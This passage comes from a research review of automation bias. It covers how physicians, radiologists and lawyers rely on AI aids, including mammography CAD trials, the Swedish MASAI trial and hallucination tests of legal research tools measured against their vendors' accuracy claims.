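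These averages include the three cases with no planted errors. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, they lowered scores in those cases by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss may have been larger among those who read a flawed recommendation.

The trial doesn't show that having ChatGPT made the physicians worse. *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), the trial's registration, describes a plan to give both groups ChatGPT, so the trial compares wrong advice with right advice. If the physicians would have scored 75% on their own, advice that was wrong in half the cases barely lowered their scores, and the gap between the groups mostly reflects how much right advice helped the others. If they would have scored 85%, the wrong advice lowered their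 scores substantially. The published results also don't show whether physicians who accepted a wrong diagnosis had looked anything up first.

Everyone in the trial took the 20-hour course, so the trial also cannot show whether the course helped, only that it did not fully protect physicians. A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether a behavioural nudge could help 72 physicians with similar training.

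### A specialised assistant that made its own mistakes

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested a specialised tool without planting errors. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. In 140 of them, an assistant made by Medsys AI listened in and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The assistant runs on GPT-4o and a smaller version of that model, and retrieves material from more than 1,000 clinical guidelines.

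Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. These included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, after adjustment for differences between doctors and cases. The average consultation took about 11% longer with the assistant, so it didn't make doctors hurry.

The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 consultations where doctors could see it, and in 29 of those 51 (57%) the doctor's first diagnosis matched it. The researchers also ran the assistant in the background of the other 120 consultations, where doctors couldn't see it. When its suggestion was wrong in those, the doctor's diagnosis still matched it 40% of the time, so doctors and the assistant often made the same mistake independently, perhaps because the symptoms pointed to the wrong disease. After adjustment, matches with wrong suggestions were 17 percentage points more common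 when doctors could see them, but the confidence interval runs from 3 points fewer to 37 points more, so it's unclear how much the visible suggestions misled doctors.

Judging by the published counts, doctors agreed with the assistant's correct suggestions in 82% of cases when they could see them and 64% when they couldn't. Seeing a suggestion therefore raised agreement by about 17 points, whether the suggestion was right or wrong. Doctors apparently couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones very well, and they benefited because the assistant was right more often than not.

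The doctors seemed to gain most from the assistant on the hardest cases, and did about 8 points worse with it on the easiest quarter. This could mean that people lose most from an aid when they least need it, but it could also result from how the researchers measured difficulty. They rated each case by how well unaided doctors did on it in the same study, usually in about three consultations. Some cases will look easy only because those doctors happened to get them right, and the assisted doctors will then tend to do worse on them by comparison, even if the assistant does no harm. Cusacovich and colleagues treat this result as exploratory.

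The study probably also makes the assistant look better than it is, because the doctors without it couldn't consult any references. One of the researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI. The study compared the assistant with no AI, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have checked suggestions from ordinary ChatGPT more closely.

The trial *Comparing OpenEvidence and GPT-4 for Diagnostic Reasoning and Management Decisions* could have helped with that question, but no results seem to be available yet. It enrolled 41 people to compare GPT-4 with OpenEvidence, a specialised tool that answers medical questions from the literature, and finished in December 2025. According to another registry entry, *Physician Response Evaluation with Contextual Insights vs Standard Engines*, each doctor uses one of the two tools to solve clinical cases in a 90-minute video session, and blinded assessors score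 the answers. The scores would show which tool leads to better answers, but to explain any difference, the researchers would also need to record what the doctors looked up.

### Citations that nobody may open

OpenEvidence gives its sources, so its makers could presumably count how often doctors open them, but no such figures appear to be public. Surveys are a poor substitute because people can misremember what they did, as pilots did when they remembered signs of a fire that never existed. *The Verification Gap*, a 2026 survey of medical trainees and professionals in Pakistan, found widespread use of AI and weak checking habits, but it relied on self-reports.

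In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) asked OpenEvidence 150 standard questions and got 4,979 citations, or about 33 per answer. A doctor who spent one minute on each citation would need more than half an hour to check a single answer. Lotan and colleagues did not confirm any of the references as fabricated, but they also did not test whether the references supported OpenEvidence's answers, which is what a doctor would need to know.

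Checking that a reference exists would therefore catch almost no errors. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 studies, reports that the tool sometimes misinterpreted sources it had cited accurately. The review also found that the tool often reinforced doctors' decisions instead of changing them. A doctor has little reason to open the references when the answer agrees with her. JMIR reports disagreement over whether specialised tools like this one are more accurate than general-purpose models.

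### Are planted errors a fair test?

The medical students got wrong alerts for half of the patients with alerts, and the physicians given planted errors got them in half of their cases. A product that failed this often would probably not stay in use. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, makes a similar objection to a mammography experiment in which 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong. It warns against applying the experiment's figures directly to practice.

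The objection is right about the overall loss. The physicians' scores fell by 14 points because half of the recommendations were flawed. If each flawed recommendation lowers the score by 28 points and only 5% are flawed, the average loss is 1.4 points.

However, each error could well do more harm in practice than in an experiment, where frequent errors make people suspicious. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier research in which highly accurate automation increased automation bias. Participants in experiments also know that someone is watching, and the students were explicitly told to double-check.

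For the students, this could not have cancelled the benefit of alerts. If the software were wrong for 5% of patients and students missed the danger in all of those cases, they would miss 12.9% of dangerous medicines overall (0.95 × 8.3 + 5), still far fewer than the 49.1% they missed without alerts. But suppose the experienced doctor from the earlier example misses only 5% on her own. With the same software and the same complacency, she would miss 6.9% (0.95 × 2 + 5), so the alerts would make her slightly worse.

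Each planted error may also do more damage than a real one, because researchers can plant it in a case that most doctors would have got right. Real tools tend to fail on confusing cases, which doctors often get wrong too, as the hidden suggestions in Madrid showed. This extra damage would work against the effect of suspicion, and nobody has measured which is larger.

Researchers could avoid the problem by using the errors a tool makes on its own and hiding its suggestions from half of the users, as Cusacovich and colleagues did, but this can require many cases. They collected 51 wrong suggestions from 140 assisted consultations because they had chosen difficult patients. With a tool that was wrong 5% of the time, they would have needed about 1,000 assisted consultations to collect as many.

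## Cleared aids for reading medical images

Researchers have measured how people perform with an officially approved, specialised aid for longer in mammography than in any other field. Screening programmes X-ray the breasts of healthy women, and a radiologist or other trained reader examines the images and decides whether to recall each woman for more tests. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom readers recall, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom they don't recall. To check the computer's work, a reader has to examine the whole image, including the parts the computer hasn't marked.

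### Software that marks suspicious spots

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software analyses a digitised mammogram and marks possible signs of cancer, such as specks of calcium or dense lumps. It is meant to stop readers from overlooking something. The reader is supposed to search the images as usual and then look again wherever there is a mark. The reader still decides whether a marked spot is dangerous.

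The FDA approved one such product, the ImageChecker, in June 1998 through its demanding premarket approval process rather than 510(k) clearance. According to its labelling, quoted in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013), "the potential for missed lesions is not increased over routine screening mammography" if readers use the device as labelled. This holds only if readers keep searching as carefully as they would without it.

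American radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of the screening mammograms that Medicare covered. The higher payment may have contributed to this increase as much as any trust in the software.

### Cancers without a mark

In a British trial, 50 readers judged 180 mammograms both with and without the ImageChecker, and on average it made no significant difference to their sensitivity or specificity. But the trial included only about 16 cancers that the software had missed. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) used a harder set of 60 cases. Half had cancer, and the software had missed 20 of those 30 cancers, marking only the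 wrong places in 11 and nothing in 9. Twenty readers from the trial saw this set with CAD, and nobody told them that the software would do much worse than before.

They did so badly that the researchers showed the same films to 19 other readers without CAD. The table gives the share of correct decisions in each group.

| Type of case | Without CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked in the right place | 90% | 81% |
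| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 66% | 53% |
| Cancer, no marks | 46% | 21% |
| No cancer, some marks | 87% | 92% |
| No cancer, no marks | 88% | 94% |

Overall sensitivity was 68% without CAD and 52% with it, while specificity was 86% without CAD and 90% with it. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. With those six excluded, readers caught 54% of the unmarked cancers without CAD and 33% with it.

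The second study was an afterthought, so the researchers couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random. The readers without CAD recalled more women in every category, including healthy women, so they may have been more inclined to recall in general. If that difference between the groups explains the 9-point gap on correctly marked cancers, the lack of a mark still has a large effect, accounting for about 16 of the 25 points on unmarked cancers.

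Alberdi and colleagues inferred less checking from these decisions but did not measure it. They suggest that readers may have stopped searching early when there were no marks, or may have noticed something odd but decided it was harmless because the software hadn't marked it. The second explanation is at least plausible, because in one experiment in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, an incorrect cue made participants more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign lump.

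It also makes some statistical sense for readers to find an unmarked mammogram reassuring. Suppose that 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, that the software marks 90% of cancers, as one early evaluation found, and that it leaves 30% of healthy women's mammograms unmarked, which is typical of the trial. A marked mammogram then has a 0.64% chance of showing cancer, only slightly above the 0.5% for all women. An unmarked one has a chance of about 0.17%. Readers therefore had better reason to feel reassured by an unmarked mammogram than to worry about a marked one, although the makers designed the software to alert them to possible cancers, not to reassure them.

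Readers did not seem to notice how badly the software was doing. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the original trial. Five found its marks more useful than before, because there were fewer distracting ones.

Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed the original trial and found that CAD helped some readers and hindered others. For the 44 less accurate readers, it raised sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. For the 6 most accurate readers, it lowered sensitivity on the 15 hardest cancers by 14.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). The break-even condition predicts this, since people who catch the most errors themselves have the most to lose.

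The result is fragile, though. Those six readers caught 40% of the hard cancers on their own and about 26% with CAD, while the other readers caught 29% on their own. The researchers chose the six because they did well without CAD, and anyone chosen for a good performance will tend to do less well the next time. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this influenced their results much, but they set the cutoffs for grouping readers and cancers after seeing the data.

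### Results in American clinics

Laboratory sets contain far more cancers and software failures than ordinary screening does. To study ordinary screening, researchers linked 429,345 mammograms of 222,135 women at 43 American facilities to cancer registries. Seven of the facilities adopted the ImageChecker between 1998 and 2002. A later registry comparison covered 625,625 digital mammograms of 323,973 women from 2003 to 2009. The 271 radiologists who read them worked at 66 facilities, and 107 of these radiologists had worked both with and without CAD.

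| Comparison | Sensitivity without CAD | Sensitivity with CAD | Specificity without CAD | Specificity with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven facilities, before and after adoption | 80.4% | 84.0% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| All 271 radiologists | 87.3% | 85.3% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| The 107 who read both ways | 89.6% | 83.3% | 89.6% | 90.7% |

At the seven facilities, false alarms clearly increased. Radiologists recalled about 30 more healthy women in every 1,000, and biopsies (the removal of tissue for testing) rose from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms. The number of cancers found barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000. The rise in sensitivity could easily be chance, because radiologists used CAD to read the mammograms of only 156 women with cancer. If anything, these radiologists were following up too much, which is hard to reconcile with complacency. In a larger follow-up of 90 facilities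 and 1.6 million mammograms, specificity fell by only half a percentage point after adoption and sensitivity did not change, according to NEJM Clinician.

The result in the third row looks more like complacency. The same radiologists missed 16.7% of cancers with CAD and 10.4% without it, and their odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Because the radiologists were compared with themselves, the difference can't be due to worse readers choosing CAD, but it could be due to differences between the clinics where they did and didn't use it, or to their using it for harder cases. Half of these radiologists used CAD for at least 93% of their mammograms, so the comparison rests on fairly few unaided readings. The researchers advised caution because the result came from a subgroup.

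The data from the two registry studies can show that radiologists with an approved aid did no better overall. They can't show whether those radiologists searched less, because neither study recorded where they looked.

Old CAD did help in some tests. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* had 19 radiologists read a set that included 31 cancers that screening had missed. They caught 32% of these cancers without CAD and 42% with it, but they also recalled more healthy women (24%, up from 17%). Radiologists who miss two thirds of these cancers on their own have little to lose by relying on software, like the medical students who missed half of the dangerous prescriptions.

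### Wrong suggestions and the reader's experience

The more recent *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch and colleagues, tested whether experience protects readers from bad advice. In the experiment, 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each. Its first 10 suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, according to MD Newsline. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this experiment's failure rate unrealistic.

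Inside Precision Medicine reports that inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for almost 80% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right, but for less than 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy in the most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, fell from 82% to 45.5%. Moderately experienced radiologists were correct for 24.8% of mammograms when the suggestion was wrong, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*.

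Experience therefore reduced the effect by about 40%. However, every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the drop combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of correct advice. A reader can also choose the wrong category and still recall the right women for further tests. The experiment measured only the final categories, so any change in how carefully people looked is an inference.

### Advice labelled as coming from an AI or a radiologist

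Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave doctors the same advice under two different labels. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, and two of the eight suggestions each doctor saw were wrong. Human experts had written all the suggestions, but half of the doctors were told that the advice came from an AI system and the other half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

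Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but the label made no significant difference to how often they reached the right diagnosis. Judging by the published standard errors, though, the label could still have changed the odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of about two. With correct advice, radiologists were right about 40 percentage points more often and the other doctors about 38, whatever the advice's supposed source. So people can distrust a source and still follow it, which is another reason not to treat trust ratings as a measure of checking.

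Gaube and colleagues also describe some doctors as particularly "susceptible". When given two pieces of wrong advice, 28% of radiologists got both diagnoses wrong and 28% got both right. But if every radiologist had a 50% chance of getting each diagnosis right, about 25% would get both wrong and 25% both right. The results are so close to chance that they give little reason to think some radiologists are naturally more gullible than others. The same is true of the other doctors, who were more easily misled on average.

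Reading some of the X-rays properly required steps such as magnifying the image or adjusting its contrast. A record of who took those steps would have been a direct measure of checking, but the results cover only ratings and diagnoses.

### What readers look at

Eye-tracking cameras come closer to measuring checking, because they record where readers look and for how long. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support detected cancer more accurately, and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. The study included 12 radiologists from 10 institutions, and American and European regulators had both cleared the aid, according to HealthDay's *AI support improves breast cancer detection accuracy in mammography* (2025). *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus* reports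 that reading took about as long with AI (30.8 seconds) as without it (29.4 seconds).

These radiologists checked less of each image and still did better, presumably because the AI usually pointed to the right places. Checking less was efficient, but it becomes a problem when the cancer is somewhere the AI didn't point to.

Chen and colleagues tested that case in a pilot study published in July 2026 (described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*). Ten readers judged 60 mammograms, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. *Automation bias in action*, an abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues that appears to describe the same study, gives the readers' median experience as 14 years. For the 14 cancers the AI missed, median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

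The readers' gaze changed much less than their sensitivity. On those 14 cases, they went from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) a second, and the fixations shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. They therefore spent about 10% less time fixating, while their sensitivity dropped by almost half. Either a small loss of attention greatly reduces sensitivity, or most of the readers looked and then decided nothing was there because the AI had flagged nothing. The engineering students in Berlin who opened every reading and still accepted a wrong diagnosis had much the same problem.

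Another result supports the second explanation. On healthy women whose images the AI had wrongly marked, readers' specificity improved from 21% to 39% when they used the AI. It is odd that false marks would lead to fewer false alarms, but readers may have taken low scores as reassurance. The tool gave each mark a score from 0 to 100 and showed those scoring 10 or more. On one normal mammogram with marks scoring 35 and 10, six of the ten readers flagged something without AI, compared with two with it. If the AI made readers less inclined to recall women in general, that would explain both the missed cancers and the fewer false alarms. It would also mean that part of the 32-point drop was not caused by searching less.

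A loss of that size can still be worth accepting if the AI helps readers enough on the cancers it detects. If an AI misses one cancer in ten and lowers readers' sensitivity on those by 32 points, it has to raise their sensitivity on the rest by about 3.6 points to keep overall sensitivity the same. If it misses one in four, it has to raise it by 10.7 points.

### The Swedish trial

The best evidence that an AI aid can improve the combined result comes from MASAI, a randomised trial within Sweden's national screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome for 105,915 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard in Sweden. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score. Two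 radiologists then read the mammograms with high scores and one read the rest, and the radiologists could see the AI's findings.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of the last round. This rate approximates how often both the AI and its users missed a cancer, although it includes some cancers that were not yet visible at screening.

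| Outcome | Two radiologists | AI and one or two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the ratio of 0.88 has a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial met its aim of showing that the AI group did no more than 20% worse. The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031). Radiologists had 44% less reading to do, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which means close to nine in ten mammograms had only one human reader.

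The gain in sensitivity overstates the benefit. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, a difference of 1.4, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, or about 0.6 at the favourable end of the confidence interval. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed before the next screening round. Finding them early may well help, because most were small but invasive, and the position paper takes this as a sign of real benefit. But every extra cancer raises the measured sensitivity, including any that would never have caused harm.

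Even on the most cautious reading, fewer radiologists with AI did at least about as well as two radiologists without it. The trial didn't measure whether radiologists checked less carefully when they saw a low score, but if they did, the harm was too small to cancel the benefit. The same paper cites studies without random assignment that also found more cancers with AI, 17% more in one and 18% more in another.

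AI may also help generalists perform more like specialists. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) describes a prospective study in which 60 general radiologists using an AI-supported workflow reached a detection rate similar to that of breast imaging specialists. This fits the older finding that weaker readers gain the most from an aid.

### Why newer aids do better

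Regulators had cleared both the old software and the new, so clearance can't explain the difference between them. Possible explanations are better accuracy, a different workflow and more careful checking. None of these studies compared a cleared aid with an uncleared one.

The table compares the ImageChecker in the British trial with the version of Transpara that MASAI used, and shows where accuracy improved. The cancer figures for Transpara come from Norwegian data in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* and count only mammograms with the top score of 10, the group that went to two readers in MASAI. The last figure is an estimate based on the reduction in readings in MASAI.

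| Share flagged | ImageChecker | Transpara, top score |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that screening had found | 90% | 87% |
| Interval cancers | 45% | 45% |
| Women without cancer | 59–77% | about 10% |

The old software flagged about as many cancers as the new, but raised far more false alarms. The comparison of cancers flagged somewhat favours the old software, because the British set included only interval cancers that experts could see when they looked back at the films, while many of the Norwegian ones were probably invisible. A reader using the ImageChecker saw about 400 marks for every cancer, at roughly two marks per mammogram and five cancers per 1,000 women. If the Norwegian figures hold in Sweden, about one woman in 20 with Transpara's top score had cancer.

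This could explain much of the old software's failure. Readers who see hundreds of false marks learn to dismiss marks, including correct ones, but can still be reassured when there are none. Relying on the software then harms their reading without giving them the benefit of its correct marks. An aid whose warnings are usually worth checking gives readers some benefit to offset that harm.

Modern AI seems to help a little even when readers use it in the old way, as marks on the screen. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a test in which one system raised sensitivity from 83% to 86% and specificity from 77% to 79%. Tests like this also made some of the old software look better than it was, so they are weaker evidence than a trial.

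Workflow matters too, because the old software looked better when it replaced a second reader. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a randomised trial of 31,057 women that compared one reader using CAD with two readers without it. Both found about the same share of cancers. American clinics mostly added CAD to a single reader and compared the result with that reader alone. MASAI changed the software and the workflow together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to its results. The two are also linked, since a programme can limit second readings to suspicious mammograms only if the software doesn't flag most mammograms.

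There is little evidence that today's readers check more carefully. Readers' sensitivity fell by about half on unmarked cancers in 2004 (from 46% to 21%) and by nearly half in 2026 (from 71% to 39%), although the two studies used different films and designs. Triage could make checking harder, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. With the Norwegian figures, mammograms below the top score would contain only about one detectable cancer per 1,000. Jeremy Wolfe, a vision researcher at Harvard quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), has asked whether triage changes how common readers think cancer is, since that affects how they search.

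One way to prevent over-reliance is to hide the AI's results from the people reading the images. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's score. If the score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This did better than ordinary double reading. A low score couldn't make the radiologists less careful because they never saw it, and the AI could add suspicious cases but not remove any that they had found.

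Showing the AI's marks later may give some of the same protection. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants who searched each image unaided before seeing the marks missed fewer cancers overall than those who saw the marks from the start, and raised no more false alarms. The software was the same, so only the timing can explain the difference. But when the marks were right, people missed 11% of cancers if they saw the marks late and 6% if they saw them immediately, perhaps because those who had already searched were reluctant to change their minds.

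## Advertised accuracy, certificates and measured errors

Breast cancer screening programmes keep records that show how often an aid and its readers miss something, but buyers of legal and clinical chatbots mostly have only the vendor's claims. Premise 3 is that a specialised tool's errors fall less than its users believe. Testing it requires both the tool's true error rate and the rate its users expect. Researchers have measured the true rate for several products but have rarely asked users what rate they expect, so this section uses the vendors' advertising as a substitute.

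### The 2024 test of legal research tools

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its legal research tool, Lexis+ AI. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, said that its AI tool CoCounsel "does not make up facts". A Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations in Westlaw's AI tool "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues tested the products because they found that none of the companies had published clear evidence for such claims.

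The researchers prepared 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not choose questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams. The answers to another 70 depended on place or time, for example because a court had overruled an earlier case. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. Legally trained researchers graded every answer by hand. Another grader re-marked 48 answers without seeing the first marks and gave the same mark 85% of the time.

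An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained even one false statement or if a source cited for a main point didn't support it. Refusals counted as incomplete, as did correct answers that gave no sources for their main points. The last column of the table excludes incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
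| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 46% |
| GPT-4 | – | – | 43% | at least 43% |

Two of the three specialised tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 mostly because they fully answered fewer questions. Their complete answers were about as likely to contain a hallucination as GPT-4's. The third tool, Lexis+ AI, was clearly more reliable than GPT-4.

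An incomplete answer does little harm if the lawyer then goes to the law library. But suppose she takes the 62% of questions that Ask Practical Law AI can't fully answer to GPT-4, and GPT-4 hallucinates on 43% of them, the same rate as on the full set. She then gets hallucinations on 17 + (0.62 × 43), or about 44, of every 100 questions, which is no better than using GPT-4 from the start.

In the test, GPT-4 had no access to the web or a legal database, and the researchers told it not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". They wanted its answers to be comparable with those of the legal tools, but both choices probably raised its error rate. The sample of 202 questions was also small enough that the 17% could plausibly be anything from 12% to 22%, and the 33% anything from 27% to 40%.

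Trick questions don't explain the high rates, because the tools were most accurate on questions with false premises and less accurate on the kinds that lawyers actually ask. The questions were difficult, but a claim to have eliminated hallucinations should hold for difficult questions too.

### Which errors a reader could catch

Magesh and colleagues also worked out what probably caused each hallucination by comparing the answer with the documents the tool had retrieved. Some hallucinations had more than one cause, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

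| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to find the relevant documents | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Relied on a source that didn't apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Misread or misreasoned from the source | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Westlaw's most common fault was to find a useful case and then misdescribe it. One answer stated that a court had recognised players' rights to what they made in the online game Second Life, when the court had only described an announcement by the defendant company. Another stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on federal law, which is impossible. Lexis+ AI more often started from the wrong document. When the researchers asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal law, it used a source about moral turpitude,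 an unrelated term.

A lawyer who reads the cited case has a good chance of catching a misreading, because the case contradicts the answer. She has less chance when the tool describes the source accurately but a different source governs the question. If careful reading exposed every hallucination that involves a reasoning error and none of the others, it would remove about 20 of Westlaw's 33 hallucinations per 100 questions and about 5 of Lexis+ AI's 17, leaving about 13 and 12. Westlaw, with twice the error rate, would then be almost as safe as Lexis+ AI for a careful reader, but far more dangerous for someone who didn't check.

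Westlaw's answers also included some statements drawn from overruled cases without citing those cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system added citations after writing the text and left out any case with a red warning flag. If so, lawyers have no citation to check for the statements most likely to be wrong.

### Claims that are true and still mislead

The researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, with a citation and a date. A different judge wrote that opinion, and hardly anyone has cited it. But the case is real and the link leads to it, so the answer is consistent with LexisNexis's promise about linked citations. Magesh and colleagues point out that, by this standard, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would be free of hallucinations.

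The promise is that the cited document exists, but the lawyer needs to know whether it supports the point. *AI on Trial*, the researchers' own summary for Stanford's AI institute (HAI), suggests that a real but irrelevant source may do more harm than an invented case because it looks authoritative.

A lawyer who checks an AI tool's citations can still miss an error. Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current, although the Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned and that carried a favourable symbol in LexisNexis's own citation-checking service. A lawyer could open the case, look at the symbol and find nothing wrong. She would have to notice that the test in *Reynolds* came from an older case that was no longer good law.

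The meaning of "hallucination" also varies between companies, and sometimes within one. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use the word only for invented cases, statutes and regulations. Another defined hallucinations as answers that "sound plausible but are completely false", which would exclude a mostly correct answer with one false sentence.

The unit of measurement matters as much as the definition. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, or about 17 sentences of ordinary length. If a third of the answers contain a false statement, and errors fall on sentences independently, only about 2.3% of sentences are false. A vendor could honestly advertise either "wrong in one answer out of three" or "98% of sentences correct". The second makes the tool sound as if it barely needs checking, but lawyers paste in whole answers, so the error rate per answer is the one that applies to them.

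### The vendors' replies

The first version of the study, in May 2024, covered Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's main AI research tool. Ask Practical Law AI answers from a collection of guides and templates rather than court decisions. The legal technology blog LawSites reported that critics said the researchers had tested the wrong Thomson Reuters product. The researchers answered that they had asked for access to the Westlaw tool three times and that the company had refused. Thomson Reuters then gave them access, and they found that the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

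Length explains part of that result. A longer answer has more room for errors, and Lexis+ AI's answers averaged only 219 words. If they had been as long as Westlaw's, with the same chance of an error per word, about 26% would have contained a hallucination instead of 17%. That increase would account for just over half of the gap between the two tools. This explanation doesn't help lawyers much, because longer answers also take longer to check.

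Both companies disputed the findings. According to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), Thomson Reuters said its internal tests had shown a lower rate, but a blog that LLRX quotes complains that the vendors have not published their internal data. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon after the test and said it had promised "not perfection", only that the linked citations were free of hallucinations. That fairly describes the company's literal claim, but a busy reader would have taken the advertisement to promise much more.

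LLRX also warns against applying the 2024 figures in 2026. The study predates LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and the version of CoCounsel that Thomson Reuters released in August 2025. The lawyer in *Farris* seems to have used CoCounsel after that date, so newer products can still make errors that a working link conceals. A single case can't show how often this happens.

### Legal tools since 2024

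Vals AI's *VLAIR* is the full report of the July 2025 test in which ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy and three legal tools scored 78% to 81%. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, collected about 200 questions from large US law firms. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing which tool had written them. With so few questions, a gap of one or two points is too small to be meaningful, so the test found no difference in accuracy between the specialised tools and ChatGPT. ChatGPT was more accurate on five of the ten types of question.

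The specialised tools did cite better sources. They averaged six points more than ChatGPT for citing relevant and valid authorities, and scored lower only on questions that needed the latest information. This is an advantage even if accuracy is equal, because a good citation makes a check quicker and more likely to succeed. Users of the specialised tools could therefore let through fewer errors if they followed the citations.

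The three legal tools were Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. None came from the two companies that dominate the market, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before it publishes, and at least one major vendor took part but didn't want its results made public, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). If vendors tend to withdraw when they do badly, the published scores make specialised tools look better than they are, though a company may also have good reasons to object to a test.

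A newer test covers the market leaders, but on a narrower task. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a given state lets people keep their benefits while they start a business. Lawyers at the US Department of Labor compile the answers every year. The researchers tested the AI tools that Westlaw and LexisNexis sell for comparing the laws of all 50 states. Westlaw promises "current and thorough findings" in its advertising. The researchers also tested STARA, which some of them had helped to build, and used an earlier study's score for general-purpose models with ordinary retrieval.

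| System | Questions answered correctly | Existing laws found | "Yes" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model with retrieval | 66% | 81% | 57% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 50% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 69% |
| STARA | 83% | 87% | 76% |

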